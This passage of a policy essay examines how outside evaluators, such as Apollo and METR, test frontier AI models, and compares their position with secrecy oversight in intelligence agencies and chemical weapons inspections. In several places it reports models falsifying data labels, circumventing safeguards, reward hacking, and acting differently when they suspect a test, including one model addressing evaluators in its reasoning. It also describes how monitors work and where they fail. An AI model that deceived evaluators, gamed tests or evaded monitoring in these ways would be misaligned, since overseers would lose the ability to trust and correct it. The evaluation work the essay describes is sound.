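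The company paused that use and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

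OpenAI found and corrected the fault itself, which is evidence against the need for outside testers. Anthropic's staff had found Mythos Preview's faults in much the same way. But only OpenAI has reported on whether its repair worked, and it chose which situations to recreate and decided which failures were minor.

### When outsiders agree with the developer

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level on the company's danger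 scale.

OpenAI had therefore reached the right answer before the institute did. The test was still useful as an independent check that the company hadn't exaggerated the danger.

Outside reviewers are often broadly satisfied with what they find. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Apollo lists its findings from 18 rounds of testing since 2024, and at least seven are reassuring overall. For example, it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it compared them with.

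In most cases where outsiders found something serious, the developer already knew at least part of it. The closest to a clear discovery came in October 2026, when testers with deep access, including some from METR, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company expanded that monitoring. Outsiders have more often measured a known fault, or made a company more candid about it, than found one that nobody inside had suspected.

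These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often outside tests find something new. Companies control what evaluators may publish, and journalists prefer bad news, so the public record could plausibly understate or overstate the rate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tests find something new. If half of those tests and 90% of the others become public, only 12% of the published cases will contain a new finding. If the press instead reports 90% of the tests with new findings and half of the others, the share will be 31%.

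Some tests never take place. Semafor reported that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, so there is no result to count. Thirteen of Apollo's 18 rounds of testing were on OpenAI's models, perhaps only because OpenAI asks more often. OpenAI wrote the summary of METR's work in the o3 system card, but METR also published its own report.

A favourable review is also only as reliable as the material the developer provides. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could check what was being withheld from the public. METR was pleased with how this went, but warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

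### Which faults need which kind of access

Having many people use a model is the best way to find faults that are rare, that appear only in unusual settings, or that become visible when people compare notes. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, ten testers will probably miss it, but a public service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Somebody still has to recognise it, and users are much better at recognising flattery than a competent lie. Restricting access removes most of this scrutiny. A developer can recover some of it by having its own staff use the model for ordinary work before release, as OpenAI did, and by letting approved customers publish what goes wrong.

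Deep access is better than wider public access for finding faults that don't show in a model's replies, such as the hidden abilities that METR looked for in GPT-5. Some of the most important claims are about what happens inside the company, such as how fast Anthropic's research was moving or whether OpenAI was monitoring its own agents. Customers couldn't have worked this out from the models' replies, however many of them had access. A few people with internal records are enough to check such claims, and wider public access would add very little.

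Neither approach works well against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51% of samples included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

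Apollo's caution depends on the other half of the samples, where the model didn't mention being tested. If the model mentioned a test in the same share of runs in the labelling test, and every falsification came from the remaining runs, the rate in those runs would still be only about 0.3%. That would be reassuring if the model hadn't noticed the test in those runs, but it may have noticed without saying so.

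Apollo's tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon suggest that reasoning records may become less useful. When Apollo asked the model whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. A model that expects people to read its reasoning could learn to write what they want to see. Apollo found much less misbehaviour in Argon than in its predecessors, but was less confident in the improvement because Argon mentioned tests much more often.

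More users would help only if one of them could detect the misbehaviour. Nobody has yet shown that white-box methods reliably catch a frontier model that has learned to deceive on its own.

The most promising check is to compare what a model does in tests with what it does in real work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. If a model falsifies labels in 0.17% of test runs and 5% of comparable jobs for customers, the tests are misleading. An evaluator would need a large sample of real sessions, chosen by someone other than the developer, and a way to tell which labels were false. Only the developer and its customers have records of these sessions, and many customers have asked the developer not to keep them.

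## How classified systems and weapons inspections combine secrecy with supervision

Spy agencies and chemical plants also hold records that outside inspectors would need to see but that the agencies and plants have good reason to protect. Governments have spent decades working out how to let a few people check such secrets without publishing them. The results are mixed, but governments have far more experience with this than AI companies do.

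### Clearances, compartments and locked rooms

Most US rules on classified information come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials can mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance (an agency's decision that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and an assigned task that requires the information. Because of this last condition, called need-to-know, a general with a Top Secret clearance can't look up the names of spies out of curiosity.

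For especially sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Only a few senior officials can create a special access programme, one of the strictest kinds. They must keep its membership reasonably small and review every year whether it still meets the order's requirements. A developer's access list works much like a compartment, but the developer can usually keep the list for as long as it likes.

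People read compartmented material in secure rooms and leave their phones outside. The computers there run on separate networks and can log who opens or copies a file. Some tasks, such as handling nuclear weapons, require two qualified people who watch each other. If one person in 1,000 would steal a secret given the chance, and partners decide independently, both would be willing to steal it in one pair in a million.

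### Rules against hiding mistakes

Under Obama's order, officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An official who classifies something must be able to describe the damage its release could do, and normally has to mark the document with their identity, a reason and a date for declassification. That date is ten years away by default and usually no more than 25.

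Anthropic was under no such rules when it cut METR's report, and it gave one general reason for all the cuts.

Anyone with authorised access to information who thinks its classification is improper is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The agency must protect the challenger from retribution and offer a review by an impartial official or panel. A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. If the agency loses, its head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Members of the public can also ask an agency to declassify a document, and can appeal to the same panel if it refuses.

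The order still appears to be in force. In August 2025, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* treated it as the governing order. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* described the system as governed almost entirely by executive order, and it linked to this order.

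People with clearances seldom take a classification challenge to the panel. It received one such appeal in the 2024 fiscal year, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA). The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Agencies may settle other challenges themselves, but one appeal is very few when millions of people hold clearances. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests paying staff who bring successful challenges in good faith.

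The public's appeals succeed more often, but slowly. In the same year the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents, and released 20 of the documents in full and six in part. People appeal when they doubt that a document needs protection, so the high success rate doesn't apply to classified documents in general. But agencies had withheld all of this material, some of it about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The panel also closed 44 appeals without a decision and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200 waiting. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

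### Who checks the people who keep the secrets

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking from inside an agency. The inspector general for the US intelligence agencies must by law report to the Director of National Intelligence every six months, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The director must then send the reports to Congress. Inspectors general have a legal right of access, so they don't have to negotiate a contract to get it. But presidents can remove them. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

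The Senate and House intelligence committees supervise the agencies from outside. Congress created the committees in the 1970s, after investigators exposed abuses by the CIA and the FBI. They can question officials in closed hearings, demand documents and cut budgets, but they can't easily tell the public what they learn.

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies classify information. Its director can even examine special access programmes. For the most sensitive ones, an agency head can admit only the director, but someone from outside the agency can still examine them. The president can refuse the office access to other information if an agency argues that the risk is exceptional.

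The office inspected five agencies in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors in 34% of the 161 documents it checked. Most often, the author had failed to list the sources that justified the classification. Eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed also had faults. Four officials at one agency still had the power to classify information, although none had classified or declassified anything for nearly 15 years. Such checks reveal careless administration, but they would rarely catch an official who classified an embarrassing memo and marked it correctly.

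The office also sees very little of what it supervises. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 49 million decisions to classify documents that drew on information already classified. A sample of 161 would be about one in 300,000 of those decisions.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects companies that hold classified information. According to HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of findings by Congress's auditors, the agency carries out less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to. A law that requires inspections of AI companies would also need to pay for enough inspectors.

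### Secrecy that kept out correction

In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that a culture of secrecy was deeply entrenched in the US government. It recommended that Congress set the rules by law and let agencies classify records only when they could show a need. Congress largely ignored that advice. It did pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes, but presidents still write most of the rules.

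Moynihan thought secrecy could mislead the government as well as the public. In the 1940s US Army codebreakers began decoding messages from Soviet spies, and Moynihan later concluded that the Army had never told President Truman. Historians disagree about how much Truman knew. The public didn't know about the messages, so Americans lacked some of the best evidence as they argued for decades about who had spied for the Soviet Union.

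The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that US agencies had failed to share information about two al-Qaeda members who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that the other, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't get them onto a watch list until August 2001. When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar, an analyst told an agent on a related criminal case that he couldn't join the search, because she believed the rules on intelligence material forbade it. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules.

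Nobody can know whether sharing this information sooner would have prevented the attacks. The commission's broader explanation is still convincing: officials risked punishment for sharing too much and gained little by sharing enough. An AI company employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a fault has similar incentives.

Agencies also kept some of the commission's records secret, including 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that presidents had received before the attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticised the fact that they were still classified after more than two decades, against the commission's stated wishes.

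### Insiders who had passed the checks

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a huge number of classified files in 2013 and gave some to journalists. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that requires broad access to computers but seldom requires reading what is on them. After the leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators.

Ten years later, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents in an online chat group. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and warned him again in October. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of the unit had deliberately failed to tell security officials what they knew. The Air Force disciplined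 15 people, and a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

Both men had clearances. Their cases suggest that need-to-know rules work poorly for the people who run the computers. Teixeira's colleagues noticed warning signs but did not stop him. AI companies have the same kind of staff, as well as contractors whom they vet much less thoroughly, as the Mythos breach showed.

Snowden's leak also exposed a failure of supervision. The NSA had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, with approval from a secret court and the knowledge of the intelligence committees. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules stopped him from telling the public. In 2015, once opponents could contest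 the programme in open court, an appeals court rejected the legal argument that the secret court had accepted and ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress ended it that year.

METR had more freedom than Wyden, because it could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

### The Senate staff in the CIA's building

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after September 11. The CIA didn't want to send millions of pages to the Senate, so its director, Leon Panetta, agreed with the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that her staff would read them in a building the CIA leased in Virginia. The CIA supplied the computers and set aside a network drive for the staff's own work. Its contractors checked every document before the staff could see it.

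In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had received were disappearing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 in February and around 50 more in May. According to Feinstein, the agency first denied this, then blamed its contractors, then claimed that the White House had ordered it. The White House denied giving the order, and the CIA apologised.

That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA study, now known as the Panetta Review. Feinstein said they found the drafts with a search tool that the CIA provided. She also said the drafts supported some of the conclusions that the CIA disputed in its 2013 response to the committee's report of more than 6,000 pages. The staff took a printed portion to a safe in the Senate without first giving it to the CIA to check. The CIA believed the committee wasn't entitled to the drafts and suspected that the staff had got past a security barrier.

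CIA employees searched the Senate staff's drive in January 2014 to find out how the staff had got internal agency documents. The agency's acting general counsel also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's report.

Feinstein described the search in a Senate speech in March. The CIA's new director, John Brennan, denied that his agency had hacked the committee's computers. But in July, the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the staff's files or caused others to. Someone had also read some of the staff's emails. Buckley found that the complaint against the staff was based on inaccurate information and that the computer specialists had shown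 a "lack of candor" in interviews.

Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, but the Justice Department prosecuted nobody. A board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the shared system. In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages, but the full report stayed classified.

The Senate staff had clearances, and their committee had legal authority over the CIA. The agency could still remove what they were reading and search what they had written, because it ran the computers. An AI evaluator who works on a developer's laptops is in the same position and has much less power to object. Evaluators therefore need to keep their notes where the developer can't search them, and the two sides need written rules about what evaluators may take away.

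The case is also good evidence for having an independent inspector. Feinstein and Brennan gave incompatible accounts, and outsiders had no way to choose between them until Buckley investigated. He worked inside the CIA, but his powers did not come from its director.

### How inspectors check what they can't fully see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans countries from making or keeping chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any of its sites. The inspected country has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection.

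An inspected site may contain other secrets, such as a missile design or a commercial process. Under a procedure called managed access, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can also ask them to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

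A host that withholds something from inspectors to protect a secret must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item has nothing to do with chemical weapons. If it covers a machine, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look from the doorway.

Random selection works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose a site has 100 buildings, five of them hide weapons work, and inspectors may enter 20. If the host can't predict or influence which 20 they choose, the inspectors have about a 68% chance of entering at least one of the five. If only one building hides anything, the chance is 20%. An evaluator could sample an AI company's internal records the same way. This would work for common misconduct but could easily miss a single serious incident.

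The evidence for managed access is weaker than its careful design suggests. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection, although countries practised them. Inspectors carried out thousands of routine visits and verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. But a country can leave weapons out of its declaration. Syria submitted an incomplete declaration after joining in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. AI evaluators have the same problem if they see only the models a company tells them about.

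### Testing AI models with classified knowledge

Some AI tests already take place inside a classified system. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since April 2024 to test whether Claude could help someone build one. Many details of nuclear weapons are secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so Anthropic employees without a clearance can't judge whether some of Claude's answers are dangerously accurate, and government experts can't tell them why an answer is dangerous. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a Top Secret computer system so NNSA specialists could question it there.

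The two organisations then built a filter for Anthropic's public service. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with staff who had no clearance. Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent, so it could test the filter without giving the government its customers' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones.

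A few hundred prompts aren't enough to measure false alarms on a service with millions of conversations, and Anthropic found that the filter flagged some innocent discussions of news from the Middle East. The public can't check the NNSA's classified tests. But this arrangement gave Anthropic a judgement it couldn't have reached by itself, and only a small part of the government's knowledge had to leave the secure system.

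The method suits nuclear weapons because the government knows more about them than any AI company does. In cybersecurity, where the White House order of June 2026 set up classified tests, much of the expertise is outside government, so keeping those tests secret shuts out more people who could find mistakes in them.

### What AI companies can copy

Companies could adopt several of these rules without waiting for a law. A developer that redacts a safety report could give a reason for each cut and a date for reviewing it. Waiting ten years for that review would be far too long, since rivals may match a model's abilities within months. The developer could also promise never to redact a passage merely to hide an error, and let at least one outsider read the full report to check. When it withholds evidence, it could commit to giving the evaluator another way to answer the question, as a host does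 under managed access.

The ban on classifying information to restrain competition is harder to adapt, because companies keep trade secrets to stay ahead of competitors, usually legitimately. A more realistic rule would let a developer hide how it trained a model, but not whether the model had crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

Voluntary rules also lack the legal force that made Buckley's investigation possible. No AI company has an inspector general with legal authority to enter, question its staff and report to a legislature. Evaluators who work inside these companies have access only by contract. European officials can seek access to models under the AI Act, but that power is narrower than a permanent right to examine everything a company does.

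Congress can summon AI companies, though this may be getting harder. *White House Order Targets Contractors Facing Congressional Inquiries* (Cordell, 2026) reported that an executive order requires federal contractors to coordinate with the White House on inquiries from Congress, and that contractors were still waiting for guidance on how agencies would apply it. Agencies can suspend or bar companies that don't comply, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reported in November. AI companies that sell to the government would presumably be covered. A committee could then find it harder to learn about a dispute between a company and the administration, such as the one over Fable 5.

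The biggest difference between a model and a secret document is that a model can act. Compartments also work less well for models. An agency can give someone the file on one weapon and withhold the others, but a model trained on both cybersecurity and biology can draw on both in every conversation, so the developer has to rely on filters to keep the subjects apart.

A model that runs a company's computers is also more like Snowden or Teixeira than like the files they took. The developer can apply need-to-know by giving it access only to the files a task requires, and can also log what it does and require approval for risky steps. The approval shouldn't come from another copy of the same model, which may fail in the same situations because it had the same training. A person or a differently trained model would be a better check, provided the first model can't persuade them to approve whatever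 it proposes.

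## Who sets the terms for outside evaluators

Most outside evaluators of AI models work under a contract with the company that built the model. That company usually chooses the evaluators, defines their task and reads their report before the public does. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, enter a chemical plant under a treaty that the plant's owner can't renegotiate.

Even government testers have depended on the companies' goodwill. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) early access to the models they were about to launch. Anthropic hadn't either, though it said it was working out how such tests could work. The Bletchley agreement was voluntary, so the institute could ask for access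 but not require it.

### What OpenAI's contracts allowed

Private evaluators got early access to some models, but they had to accept limits on what they could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had approved it in writing. The company said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

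One excerpt treats every unreleased model as confidential, along with anything the model writes for a tester. This includes individual versions of a model, so an evaluator who found a serious fault in an early version would need OpenAI's permission to report it, even after the company had released a later version. Anthropic published a finding of this kind when it released Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

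The contract's terms were also confidential. Evaluators who thought the rules were too strict couldn't disclose them unless OpenAI agreed, so it was hard for readers of a favourable report to judge how freely the evaluators had written it. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts.

OpenAI offered to pay all its outside evaluators, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. Evaluators who want another contract still have a reason to please the company.

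In June 2026 METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but protecting secrets is a weaker justification for involving communications staff, who look after the company's reputation.

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes how the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments.

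The evaluators praised the access they had received and stated that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. This is good evidence that they weren't hiding an important fact. But a company's comments on tone can make a finding sound less serious without removing any facts, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell how much those comments changed it.

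### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised outsiders much more than this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, starting immediately. They would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same, as the first step in a plan to slow AI development.

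OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, according to Radar Digital, OpenAI published a document in which it supported editorial independence for evaluators but stressed the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

Both companies were under pressure. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed politicians, and a few days before the pledges the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The pledges left a lot to negotiate. An ordinary employee can't read everything in a company but can usually ask colleagues questions and follow their discussions. "Employee-like access" could mean that evaluators can do this too, or only that they can use some of the same tools.

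Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

### Five conditions for evaluators inside a company

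On September 18 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what the pledges should mean in practice. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Under the letter's first condition, evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. An AI company shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings. The company should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.

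The third condition is openness. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of work, and to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and secure their funding even if they embarrass the company. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. This access includes private conversations with relevant employees.

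Several signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt of the non-profit research lab Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, run organisations that could do such work. They would benefit from a rule that every developer must embed evaluators and guarantee their funding. That is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, though the ban on other business with AI companies would cost some evaluators money.

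The conditions on openness and access are difficult to combine. The more an evaluator sees, the more the company has to fear from what the evaluator may publish, so a company that is generous with one will probably resist the other. The retaliation condition is hard to meet while the company pays evaluators directly, because it can always decline to renew their contracts. Evaluators could be more confident if the company had to pay several years' fees into a fund controlled by someone else.

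The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate, as an example of terms that companies could adopt more widely. METR and Transluce have already used it. With a common standard, evaluators don't each have to negotiate every clause alone, and readers can see where a contract falls short. The letter also warns that embedded evaluators should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

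### The argument over publication

The companies were less generous in contract negotiations than in their pledges. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

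Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. It is reasonable to worry that an inexperienced evaluator could mistake a broken test for a dangerous model, but Anthropic could correct such errors by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. A right of approval also lets it block an accurate report, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

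OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. That is less restrictive than the contract terms it had published a year earlier.

Stan reported that a contract Reuters examined allowed evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent, but Radar Digital reported that contracts forbade this. Radar Digital's account is more plausible because it is consistent with OpenAI's published excerpts and with both companies' wish to protect their secrets.

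### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety and oversight bodies. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the team that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misalignment, and had helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

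In the letter, all three deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say they believed their contacts with outside groups were within the scope of their jobs. Korbak's work on the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its rules as the investigation went on. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this with executives and board members and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

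Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell from the letter alone who is right, because OpenAI has the emails and access records that could confirm or contradict it. Any company has to be able to dismiss staff who pass on its secrets, and if OpenAI had good evidence that the three did this, their work on safety would be no defence. OpenAI could let an independent person examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion, much as the CIA's inspector general did when the agency and the Senate gave incompatible accounts.

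The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less useful, whatever the reasons for them. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records matter and which tests staff distrust. Employees who think Korbak lost his job for talking too freely to METR will say less to the next evaluator. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, which would help even if the dismissals were justified. It also asks the company not to use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or reduce evaluators' access.

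Koch (2026), in the Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his objection also applies to embedded evaluators. Evaluators who get most of their information from employees depend on what those employees feel able to tell them.

### The four agreements

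OpenAI continued to work with METR. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. The team would investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the systems that control either. Apollo planned to examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a monitor reading a model's reasoning would detect it.

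METR took on a more precisely defined task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it does well on a task, which can also teach it to cheat. METR can examine saved versions of the model, records of its actions and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR decides what to look for within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitoring system.

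Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, mainly for their own use, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is evidence of independence, but people who read Goodfire's findings should know that one of its clients reportedly considered buying it.

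Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to test how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

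Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore leave out the kind of model that caused the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. That prevents OpenAI's managers from keeping a serious finding from the board, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on it.

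### Apollo's terms and the five conditions

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. The agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

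Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

| AI Evaluator Forum's condition | Apollo's terms at OpenAI | How far they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Apollo writes the reports; OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable | Mostly for findings, less so for evidence |
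| Several evaluators with varied expertise | METR, Transluce and Goodfire work at OpenAI too, on different questions | Partly; the first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness about methods, access and findings | Apollo can publish its methods and limits; OpenAI can redact evidence, and employees' statements need attestation or independent support | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation | The redaction rule protects unfavourable findings, but doesn't guarantee Apollo future work | Weakly |
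| Access like that of senior risk staff | Selected models, data, monitoring records and researchers | Not met |

The terms in the last row drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team could speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approached them, they would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work.

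OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her statement is compatible with the criticism, since evaluators can have much deeper access than before and still have much less than an employee. Transluce did not consider its own project comparable to employee-level access.

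The rule on approaching employees is probably worse than the lack of Slack access. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a danger needs to be able to tell an evaluator without the company finding out. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer who isn't on the list can't do this in any detail. OpenAI could protect its secrets by allowing private conversations but limiting what evaluators publish from them.

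### The dispute over scope

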